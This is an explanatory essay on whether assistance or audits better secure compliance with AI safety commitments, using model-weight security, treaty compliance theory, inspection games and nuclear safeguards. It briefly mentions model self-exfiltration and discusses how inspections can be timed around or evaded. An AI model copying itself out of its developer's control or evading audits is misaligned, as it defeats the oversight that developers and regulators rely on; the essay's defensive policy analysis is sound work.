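# Assistance and Audits as Ways to Secure Compliance with AI Safety Commitments

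## AI safety commitments, assistance and audits

An AI safety commitment is a stated obligation to develop, test, store or release AI in a way that limits the harm it can do. Companies have made such commitments publicly, legislators have written some into law, and governments have begun to discuss what they might promise each other. A party may fail to keep its commitment because it lacks the means, because it gains from breaking it, or because nobody settled what the commitment requires.

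Other people usually have a stake in an AI safety commitment, such as a regulator or a rival company that has made the same one. They can give the company or state whose compliance they want to secure (the counterparty) assistance, meaning money, equipment, tools, training or advice that enables it to comply. They can also use an audit, in which someone other than the counterparty assesses whether it has complied. Both draw on the same short supply of experts. A security engineer who is rebuilding one developer's access controls can't inspect another's at the same time, so anyone with a budget has to choose between assistance and audits, at least at the margin.

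### What the commitments look like

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the US government, and eight more joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) includes a promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" (the files that hold a trained model). According to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, companies would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, restrict access to staff whose jobs require it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Nobody settled who would check compliance, as AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta,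 Microsoft* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement. Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this was still unsettled.

Many later pledges are conditional. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, calls them if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay deployment or development until it does. In his worked example, a developer whose model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction may store that model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a similar collective pledge, in which companies promised to write and follow safety frameworks that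 set risk thresholds and the measures each threshold triggers. To check compliance with a conditional commitment, someone has to establish first whether the condition has been met, and then whether the developer has done what it promised.

A law can require the same measures that developers pledge to take. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 55(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, which obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones) to protect those models against unauthorised access, release or theft. An accompanying Code of Practice specifies access controls, encryption, defences against insiders, independent testing and simulated attacks. It also covers self-exfiltration, where a model copies itself out of its developer's control.

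States have committed to much less among themselves. At the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but this is little more than an agreement to keep working on the problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes nuclear arms control as its model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states have renounced nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear sites. In an AI treaty, each state could promise that every developer on its territory will keep the weights of dangerous models secure, and let the other parties check. When states audit each other's compliance with an agreement, the audit is called verification.

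### A developer that has promised to protect its weights

A commitment to protect model weights from theft could appear in a pledge, a statute or a treaty, and it illustrates what assistance and audits do. Weights are the mathematical parameters with which a model turns inputs into outputs. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying for its development. Theft is also a safety concern because many safeguards reside in the weights themselves, and a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but this is only weak evidence of good protection because thefts may have gone undetected.

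How hard it is to keep the 2023 pledge depends on who is trying to steal the model weights. In a 2024 report for RAND, a US research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers each could stop. They also identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer at SL3 can probably stop a cybercrime syndicate or a disloyal employee. SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to a thousand people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. The pledge doesn't specify which attackers a company must stop, so companies could claim to honour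 it whether they can keep out a foreign intelligence service or only amateurs.

Capacity is the money, skills, technology and administrative control that a party needs to comply, and the requirements at SL5 are severe. The draft standard calls for a network with no outside connection, isolated enclaves within it for the machines that handle weights directly, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit works because weights are large. Sending one terabyte over a one-megabit-per-second connection takes about three months, so a thief who got past every other control would still have to go unnoticed for that long.

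Some of this cannot be bought, or cannot be bought quickly. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers need years to develop hardware security features, and leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers also lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold.

### What a helper does and learns

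Helping a developer starts with what it lacks. Thiergart and her co-authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that offers such help by bringing together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard helps security teams by listing what to build and, more usefully, what to order first. Other organizations might pay for the hardware, or lend people to attack the developer's systems and then repair what they broke.

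Governments can supply information. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a US sharing centre where security agencies would give developers profiles of attackers, undisclosed software flaws and live alerts, and developers would provide incident reports and details of new attacks in return. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA gave modest help of this kind by warning of Chinese distillation campaigns, as Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. Distillation, which means training a copy on a model's answers, doesn't require stealing the model's weights, so the warning bears only indirectly on a promise to protect them.

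The developer learns from this help how attackers work and what would stop them. The helper learns where the developer is weak, and may learn it early, because people have a reason to volunteer problems they hope someone will fix. But the helper sees mostly the part it is working on. If it installs a new access system, it knows that the system worked that day, but not whether a researcher in a hurry copied the weights to a machine outside the system a month later.

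### What an auditor does and learns

An auditor starts from the text of the promise. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. They count information security, including theft of a model, among the risks an audit should cover. (They also use "verification" for confirming any specific claim, a wider sense than the one between states.)

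*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework. The reviewer can translate the framework into a list of controls and check whether each one exists. To check the controls on model weights, the reviewer might compare the list of people with access against the list of people whose jobs require it, read the logs, interview engineers and inspect the monitoring system. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer what they have not told their managers, but they may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or want to protect their pay.

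This kind of access matters because companies have fair reasons to publish little about their security. Wang and colleagues scored companies only from public documents, and they acknowledge that a company could keep its promise without leaving public evidence. An auditor with access to the company's internal operations can distinguish such a company from one that has done nothing.

An auditor's finding is about a particular promise. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance, whether the company does what its framework requires, from adequacy, whether doing so is enough to control the risk. A developer that promised to keep out criminals can pass a compliance review and still be vulnerable to a foreign state. The finding may also not explain why the company broke its promise. An auditor who finds forty unneeded names on an access list cannot tell from the list alone whether the security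 team was overstretched or managers preferred fast research to tight control.

Helpers and auditors both need close access to what they want to protect. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who spotted a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's stored data. This risk is secondary for most safety commitments, but a careless audit could help break a commitment to prevent theft.

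### Findings, consequences and timing

Enforcement means imposing consequences when a breach is found, such as a fine, a lost contract or an order to stop a training run. An audit only determines whether there was a breach. Homewood and colleagues list possible responses to a bad review, including delaying certain activities until the company fully complies, delaying them until it complies in key areas, and delaying nothing. A company that chose the last option could fail a thorough audit and still release its model on schedule. The audit might still have some effect, because people tend to work more carefully when they expect one, and customers or directors who see the result can act on it.

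Penalties can also exist without audits. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its published framework, but provides no independent check on whether companies follow their frameworks.

An audit can also take place before or during the activity it checks. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they call for periodic deep assessments, reviews triggered by events such as a new release, and continuous automated monitoring. To help secure a dangerous model's weights, an inspector could examine the data centre before the developer moves the model into it, then monitor outgoing traffic while the model is there. Checking afterwards is less useful for this commitment than for many others,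 because an investigator who reads the logs after a theft can establish who was at fault, but nobody can recover the copies.

### One body in both roles

A single organisation can both assist AI developers and audit them, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, shows. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, reported agreements in May under which CAISI evaluates models before launch and continues testing afterwards, which sounds like an audit. But Microsoft welcomed the centre's "technical, scientific and national security expertise", and Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* adds that the company and government scientists will develop shared datasets and testing workflows, which sounds more like assistance. Brundage and colleagues record that earlier pre-release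 tests by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. Those tests were assistance if the testers only passed on what they found, but they would have worked as an audit with consequences if a release had depended on the result.

The NSA is in a similar position. It issued the warning about distillation, and it also has a key role in the US government's voluntary model-testing programme, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Sharing staff and access between the two roles saves effort, and a tester who has already helped to secure a system knows where to look. But a developer may be less frank with a helper who will later grade it, and Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers who also sell a company other services have a conflict of interest that can lead them to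 pass it when they shouldn't.

### The question to settle

Suppose a government can spare ten security engineers for a year and wants AI developers to keep their promises about protecting model weights. It could lend the engineers to a young company with two security staff, send them to inspect a rich company that would have to slow its research to reach SL5, or keep them to check a rival state's compliance with a treaty. Whether assistance or audits work better may depend on the counterparty, how demanding the commitment is, and how many engineers have already been sent. So the government needs to know, for each party and commitment, whether the next unit of effort would do more to secure compliance as help or as checking. Effort here includes money and expert time, as well as the access a counterparty is willing to grant, which may run out first.

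## Why parties fail to keep commitments

Whether a spare engineer does more good helping a counterparty or inspecting it depends on why the counterparty would otherwise break its commitment. AI safety commitments are only a few years old, but treaty scholars have debated the same question since the early 1990s. The management school attributes most breaches to incapacity or unclear terms and considers help and dialogue the best response. The enforcement school holds that demanding agreements give parties a reason to cheat, so monitoring and penalties are necessary. *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum* (Crossen, 2003) places the two schools at opposite ends of a range, with theories about fairness and reputation in between.

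### The management school

*On Compliance*, by the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993), is the best-known statement of the management view. It assumes that states generally tend to keep their agreements, for three reasons. First, governments don't have the resources to reassess every obligation, so officials tend to follow existing rules, and a colleague who wants to break one openly has to argue hard for it. Second, states can refuse treaties that don't suit them, and years of negotiation adjust the text to their interests. Third, officials feel some duty to obey the law. The evidence for this sense of duty is circumstantial. Governments take great care over the wording of treaties, which would make little sense if nobody expected to be constrained by it.

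Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that they assume, rather than demonstrate, that states tend to comply. Lawyers often repeat Louis Henkin's remark that nearly all states keep nearly all their obligations nearly all the time, but Chayes and Chayes know of no evidence for it. It is also unclear how anyone would measure compliance. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait while respecting its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the three borders against the two invasions. They consider the rival claim, that states keep promises only when doing so serves their interests, equally untestable, so they choose between the assumptions by how useful they are. Someone who wants to improve compliance and assumes that states act only on self-interest will end up recommending sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and seldom used.

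If states are inclined to comply, something other than a decision to cheat must explain their breaches. Chayes and Chayes offer three explanations, one of which is ambiguity. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibited import quotas, so when American steelmakers wanted protection, the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". It is debatable whether this broke the agreement. More detailed drafting helps only up to a point, because precise rules create loopholes. The 2023 pledge to protect model weights is also ambiguous, because it does not specify which attackers the weights must be protected against.

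Another cause is that some parties lack the capacity to comply. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments run such tests. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent is much harder to keep, since the emissions come from power stations and cars. The government has to pass a law, write regulations and make thousands of private parties obey them. Some governments also struggle to report on their compliance. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. The treaty's expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't report fully without technical help.

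Bhutan had similar trouble for about a decade with its hazardous waste reports under the Basel Convention, according to The Loop's *Not just carrots and sticks*. The convention's implementation committee provided training, technical assistance and money, and by 2020 Bhutan had submitted complete reports. This is a clear case of a party that was willing to comply but unable to. It is also an easy case, because a country gives up very little by reporting its waste.

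The remaining cause is the time that compliance takes. A treaty may require economic changes that take years, so a party halfway through making them can look like a violator if it is judged at a single moment. Negotiators often allow for this. For example, the START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union spread its cuts in nuclear weapons over seven years.

Chayes and Chayes add that a lawyer would regard ambiguity, incapacity and delay as defences. If the party acted in good faith and the other parties accept its defence, there was strictly speaking no violation. This is a humane way to run a treaty, but it gives every party that has broken a commitment a reason to claim one of these defences.

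### Selection and depth

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties and that penalties have contributed little to this, but they dispute the inference that penalties are unnecessary. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have damaged music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier pieces. She can learn little about the effect of the cuts from the number of mistakes unless she accounts for the difficulty of the music.

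States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating terms that they expect someone to break. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean that states will keep any agreement without the threat of penalties, or only that they avoid agreements that would need such a threat. This is a selection problem, because the treaties available for study are not a fair sample of the treaties states could have made.

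Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so they suggest comparing the treaty's terms with the situation when the parties signed, or with the trend up to then. By this measure, some famous agreements look shallow. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent.

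The same caution applies to companies that write their own safety frameworks. A developer that promises to run tests it already runs will have an excellent compliance record, but that record doesn't show that it would also keep a promise to pause a profitable project.

The two schools are closer on audits than their names suggest. According to Downs and colleagues, the management school recommends better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial assistance, and more transparency. It even expects the prospect of discovery to deter deliberate violators when no sanctions follow. The schools disagree mainly about whether a violation found by an audit needs to be penalised.

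### Why deeper agreements need stronger penalties

Downs and colleagues support their argument with a model of two states that would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they had no treaty. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more if only the other cut, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma. The treaty requires equal cuts. If one state cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a fixed number of periods. The treaty survives only if a state would lose at least as much during the punishment as it would gain by cheating.

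Parties give future losses less weight than gains today. One model of tariff treaties uses a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that a benefit one period away counts for 95 percent of the same benefit now. At that rate, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of two periods of punishment. Larger cuts require longer punishment, and even a threat to punish forever supports a cut of at most 37.19 percent.

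The temptation to cheat grows quickly as the agreed tariff cut gets deeper. If the benefit a state gets from the treaty in one period counts as 1, losing it for one period is a loss of 0.95 in today's terms, losing it for two periods is a loss of 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85, and losing it forever is a loss of 0.95/(1 − 0.95), or 19. One period is too short to deter cheating on the 5 percent cut and two are enough, so the one-off gain from cheating must be worth between 0.95 and about 1.85 periods of treaty benefits. At a cut of 37.19 percent, it is worth 19 periods. The article's appendix suggests that this happens because payoffs are approximately quadratic near the starting tariffs, so the gain from cheating grows with the square of the cut, while the benefit from the treaty grows roughly in proportion to the cut.

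The exact ceiling of 37.19 percent depends on the payoffs in this example and on the punishment being a return to high tariffs, so it should not be applied to arms control or AI. Downs (1998) points out in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that a penalty can take any form that hurts the violator enough, such as a fine, a cancelled loan or exclusion from some other agreement. The size of the penalty should depend on what the violator gains, not on the harm to the victim. Deterring a breach that would save a state $20 million takes a larger penalty than deterring one that would save it $2 million.

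Some agreements need little enforcement because, once states have agreed on the rules, no state gains by breaking them. Examples include rules for transferring money between banks and handling emergencies at sea. Downs says game theory can't predict how many agreements are of this kind.

### What each side can prove

The management school can cite parties, such as Bhutan, that failed to comply because they lacked the means and complied once they had help. It can also cite good overall records. Crossen reports that a large comparative study of environmental treaties, led by Edith Brown Weiss and Harold Jacobson, found that compliance with the five it examined was comparable to or better than compliance with domestic law in the United States and with Community law in the European Union. But a good record on existing treaties doesn't establish that states would keep harder ones without penalties.

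The enforcement school can prove that deeper agreements need larger penalties if cheating pays, but it can't prove from a model that cheating usually pays. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument has little force if such temptations are rare in practice, and that nobody can observe the payoffs directly. They therefore look for deep agreements without enforcement, expecting to find few. Those they find include START and the treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and reduced conventional forces in Europe. They respond that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier arms programmes are a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. This may well be true, but the same reasoning could be used to set aside any deep treaty without penalties, on the grounds that circumstances had changed.

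Neither confusion nor poverty can explain some breaches. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s allowed the United States to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the two it converted were closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Both navies were capable of measuring the ships they built. Ambiguity did play a part in the dispute over Japanese fortifications in the Pacific, because the treaty never defined a naval base. In international fisheries, rich states that could have afforded to monitor their catches often didn't, because they saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while others ignored the quotas.

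The evidence from oil tankers doesn't clearly favor either school. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were between three and more than thirty times the limit. A new convention then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. The management school claims this as a success for transparency, since an inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator some $20,000 a day. Both changes came in together, so the case supports inspection backed by penalties but doesn't show how much each contributed.

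Statistics don't fully settle the dispute either. Downs found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. The enforcement school would predict this, but the same correlation would appear if governments that cared a great deal about a problem wrote both strict obligations and strict penalties, whether or not the penalties had any effect. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of the field, the political scientist Beth Simmons (2010) warns that almost all studies of treaty effects have this kind of problem, because states choose both the terms and whether to join, and that the statistical remedies are highly imperfect.

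The evidence for the management school comes largely from shallow commitments and from duties that require effort but little sacrifice of advantage, while the enforcement school's best cases involve parties that stood to gain by cheating. Each school can be right about its own cases, and the political scientist Jonas Tallberg argues that help and penalties work best in combination. When choosing between assistance and audits, asking which kind of case a given counterparty presents is more useful than asking which school is right.

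### Intention and capacity

Weiss and Jacobson classify countries by whether they intend to comply and whether they have the capacity to. Their study covered Brazil, Cameroon, China, Hungary, India, Japan, Russia, the United States and the European Union. In *Engaging Countries*, de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (1999) summarise a talk in which Weiss and Jacobson set out the study's practical conclusions.

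A country with a strong intention to comply and strong capacity needs only what they call sunshine methods, such as reporting, on-site monitoring and public scrutiny. One with strong intention but weak capacity needs money, training and technology. Some form of coercion may be appropriate for a country that is able to comply but doesn't want to. Where both intention and capacity are weak, they recommend all three approaches. In this scheme, audits mainly keep willing and able parties compliant, but coercion also depends on what audits find.

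Weiss and Jacobson found that administrative capacity was crucial, but only relative to a treaty's demands, and they considered intention a prerequisite for any compliance. A later statistical study, *Does capacity increase compliance?* (2020), examined 31 states over three decades of European cooperation against air pollution and found that states with more capacity complied less. The author conjectures that the effect of capacity depends on whether a state intends to comply. Selection might also contribute, if richer states accepted more demanding targets. The result counts against the view that more capacity brings more compliance regardless of motive.

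The scheme has two weaknesses as a guide to action. It works only if outsiders already know what a party intends. It also presents intention as a trait of the country, although the same government may willingly keep one promise and evade another that is more burdensome. A model that replaces intention with what a party gains and loses by complying deals with the second problem and makes the first easier to see.

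### An illustrative model

Suppose a company has promised to protect its model weights. Complying costs it k, the implementation cost, which covers equipment, staff and so on. It also costs g, the forgone advantage, which might be the lead over rivals that the company loses because tight security slows its research. In return the company gets a benefit of its own, b, since it doesn't want thieves to have its weights either. If it breaks the promise, others find out with probability p, and it then suffers a loss of L from fines, cancelled contracts or damage to its reputation. A company that is able to comply does so when

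k + g − b ≤ pL

The left side is the net cost of complying, and the right side is the expected loss from a breach. Assistance reduces the part of k that the company pays itself, and audits raise p. Neither changes L, which depends on enforcement. Technical help also doesn't replace g. The model is only an illustration. It assumes the company knows all these quantities, cares only about averages, and never faces a false accusation.

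In an invented example, three companies each have b = 4, p = 0.2 and L = 20. The expected loss from a breach is pL = 4, so a company that is able to comply does so as long as k + g ≤ 8.

| Company | k | g | Net cost of complying | Expected loss from breach | Outcome | What would secure compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Able but unwilling | Aid of 2, or p = 0.3 |
| B | 2 | 30 | 28 | 4 | Able but unwilling | Neither full aid nor p = 1 |
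| C | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Willing, but can raise only 5 | Aid of 2; no audit |

Company A is close to complying. Aid of 2 would be just enough, because it lowers the company's net cost to 4. Better audits that raise p to 0.3 would also be just enough, because they increase the expected loss to 6. Aid of 1 with p at 0.25 would work too. Audits are the better choice if raising the chance of detection by ten percentage points costs less than 2, and otherwise aid is. This is the only one of the three cases in which aid and audits are true substitutes.

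Even if someone paid Company B's whole implementation cost, the company would still gain 26 by breaking its promise, before counting any penalty. Certain detection would impose a loss of only 20, so full aid and certain detection together would still fail. A loss of 28 would be enough if detection were certain, but at the original detection probability it would take a loss of 140. Alternatively, someone could reduce g, for instance by getting rivals to accept the same restriction so that the company no longer falls behind.

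Company C would like to comply because its net cost of 3 is below the expected loss of 4, but it needs 7 up front and can raise only 5. Audits would not supply the missing 2, and a fine paid out of the same budget would make the shortage worse. Aid of 2 solves the problem. More time might also solve it, because a company that can set aside 5 a year will have enough in the second year. Chayes and Chayes make this point about time. Detection still matters a little, because Company C would rather keep its money if nobody would ever find out. After receiving aid of 2, it remains willing to comply only if the probability of detection is at least 0.05.

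The cases also suggest that a commitment can be deep for two different reasons. It may be expensive to carry out (k), or it may require a party to give up something valuable (g). Helpers can pay for a new data centre, but they can't give a company back a year's lead over its rivals. The enforcement school's warning therefore applies most strongly to commitments with a large g. If the depth comes from k, assistance may do much to secure compliance.

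### Telling inability from unwillingness

Each company knows its own k, g and b, and has reasons to misreport them. An outsider can directly observe only that A, B and C have all failed to protect their weights, and perhaps that all three say they are short of money.

Company B has the most to gain from claiming to be Company C, with costs of 7 and a budget of 5, and asking for aid of 2. If it gets the money, its real implementation cost is fully covered and it still prefers to break its promise, so it can spend the 2 on something else. The claim may also protect it from penalties, because L falls if the other parties accept incapacity as a defence, as Chayes and Chayes say they often do. A regulator that has met several companies like B may make the opposite mistake and punish a company like C for something it couldn't avoid.

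A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk shows how long an excuse for a breach can hold up, although the excuse there was ambiguity about the radar's purpose rather than a lack of means to comply. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles required each side to put any early-warning radars it built on the edge of its territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The United States could see where it was, but the Soviet government maintained that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The two governments argued for years before the Soviet side admitted the breach. The Soviet Union had earlier built radars up to four hundred kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge of the country, and some observers thought the lack of an American reaction had encouraged it to go further.

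A party's wealth helps show whether it is unable or unwilling to keep a commitment, since a rich party's claim that it can't afford to comply is hard to believe. Wealth is weaker evidence when the commitment is to secure AI than when it is to count fish, because money alone can't buy everything that the strictest security requires.

Another approach is to offer help and see whether the party complies. Company C complies if it gets aid of 2, but the same aid doesn't change what Company B does. The offer can be worth making even if the party is probably like B. If compliance is worth 20 to the outsider and the aid costs 2, the offer is worthwhile on average when the chance that the party is like C is better than one in ten. This assumes that the outsider loses only the aid if the attempt fails. If the attempt also takes a year, and someone steals the weights in the meantime, the outsider loses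 much more than 2.

Outsiders can also test a party's sincerity by asking it to take a burdensome step in advance. Simmons explains that a government that means to keep an agreement will accept a burden at the outset that an opportunistic one would refuse. Winning a difficult vote in parliament to ratify a treaty can serve this purpose. A cash deposit would be a bad test for a company that is already short of resources, because it can't afford one and the test would exclude a party that deserves help. It would be better to ask for something that a poor but sincere party can give easily, such as access to its accounts, its hiring records and the engineers who say they are overstretched. A company that is hiding its motives has more to lose from this access than one that is merely short of staff. Refusal isn't proof of bad faith, though, since an honest company may have trade secrets to protect.

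Even full access may not show whether a company is unable or unwilling to comply, because capacity is partly a choice. Company C can raise only 5, but perhaps only because its board prefers to spend the rest on research. In that case the head of security is unable to comply and honestly says so, but the people who set the budget are unwilling. If an outsider provides the missing 2, the board may cut its own allotment to 3 the next year.

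## How audits work and where they fail

An audit affects a party's decision by raising p, the probability that others find out about a breach. How much it raises p depends on several steps, and failure at any one can waste the work done at the others.

An auditor checking a developer's promise to protect its model weights needs a specific standard. "Strong security" is too vague, but the auditor can check a rule that only forty named people may open the weights and that every access must be logged. The auditor also needs access to the log and to the people who maintain it. Reading the whole log is rarely practical, so the auditor takes a sample. If someone not on the list opened the weights on seven days last year, an auditor who reads the entries for 30 randomly chosen days has about a 45 percent chance of including at least one of those seven. Reading 60 days raises the chance to about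 72 percent. The auditor then has to recognise the entry as a breach and report it honestly. Finally, someone who receives the report has to impose a consequence.

The detection probability p equals q × d, where q is the chance that an auditor inspects during a given period and d is the chance that an inspection finds and reports an existing breach. In the compliance model, Company A would keep its promise if p rose to 0.3. If d is 0.6, the auditor has to inspect with a probability of 0.5 to reach that level. An auditor who notices 60 percent of breaches but reports only half of those has a d of 0.3 and would need to inspect every period. If d is lower still, even one inspection every period won't deter Company A. Spending on better audits may therefore be more effective than spending on more frequent ones.

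### Why some cheating persists

The values of q and d also depend on how each side reacts to the other. Inspection games are mathematical models of this interaction. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines them as games in which an inspector checks whether another party (the inspectee) keeps a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking, and any breach is strategic. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned early studies of such games in the 1960s.

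*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses a simple case, ticket inspection on public transport, after Munich's city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Suppose, using invented prices, that a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and each check costs the operator €1.50. If every passenger paid, the operator would save money by dismissing its inspectors. But passengers who cared only about money would then stop paying, and inspections would become profitable again.

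The two sides settle where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The operator checks 5 percent of passengers, because at that rate the expected fine, 5 percent of €60, equals the fare. 2.5 percent of passengers travel without a ticket, because at that rate the fines from an average check, 2.5 percent of €60, cover its cost. So the rate of cheating is the cost of a check divided by the fine, and doesn't depend on the fare. A higher fare leads to more checks, while cheaper checks or a higher fine lead to less cheating.

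After several years of audits that find nothing, a safety regulator will be tempted to move its engineers to other work, even though it doesn't depend on fines for income. That temptation is enough for some cheating to continue.

In Munich, fines would have covered the cost of inspections if both sides had behaved as in the model. Avenhaus suggests that the fines fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them. He also notes that the inspectors did not take enough account of differences in how often, when and how far passengers travel.

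Cheating can disappear in a model where inspection costs nothing. Avenhaus describes an arms control agreement in which a state gains from an undetected breach and suffers a penalty for a detected one. If the gain is 10 and the penalty 30, the state complies as long as the chance of detection is above 10/(10 + 30), or 25 percent. (A state that is caught also loses its gain, whereas Company A kept what it had saved.) But this changes if inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse an honest state and the error hurts both sides. Like the wages of ticket inspectors, false alarms give an inspector who is certain that the state will comply a reason not to inspect, and without inspection the state no longer has a reason to comply.

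The inspector can escape this trap by committing in advance, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector promises always to inspect and announces how sensitive its tests will be. More sensitive tests catch more breaches but also raise more false alarms, so the inspector chooses the lowest sensitivity at which the state gains nothing by cheating. The state then complies. This works only if the state believes the announcement, so the inspector must be ready to keep checking parties it expects to find innocent. A budget it can spend only on inspections would probably help.

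An inspector with few visits must also decide when to use them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) gives formulas for this. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use over four quarters, and a party that is caught in a breach loses as much as it would have gained from a successful one. The inspector should visit in the first quarter with a probability of one in five. If it still has the visit, the probability should rise to one in four in the second quarter, one in three in the third, and certainty in the fourth. If it always came in the same quarter, the party could safely cheat in the other three. Even the best random schedule is a weak deterrent here, because a party that wants to commit one breach can still expect to gain 60 percent of what it would get if the breach were certain to succeed. If the inspector commits to its random schedule beforehand, the party behaves legally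 while a visit remains. Nothing deters the party after the last visit, so the inspector should avoid revealing that it has none left.

Surprise also reduces the penalty needed to deter a breach. In another of Avenhaus's models, there is one inspection during the year and a thorough one at the end that finds any breach. A violator gains more the longer its breach goes undetected. If the earlier inspection never errs but the violator can see it happen, the violator can start the day after, so the penalty must exceed half of what a full year's breach would be worth. If the violator can't tell when the inspection takes place, a penalty of about 37 percent of that value is enough. A remote check of records may be easier to hide than a visit by people in a van.

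### Accounting for nuclear material

The IAEA's nuclear safeguards are the most developed system of international inspection. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors compare the declaration with the operators' records, count and weigh items, take samples for laboratory analysis, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

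The core of the system is material accounting. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the closing stock. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", and it is seldom zero because every measurement has error. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could have 80 kilograms unaccounted for even if nothing was stolen. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) therefore treats inspection as an extension of a statistical test. The inspector must judge whether the difference is too large to be chance, while also allowing for an opponent who chooses how to hide the loss.

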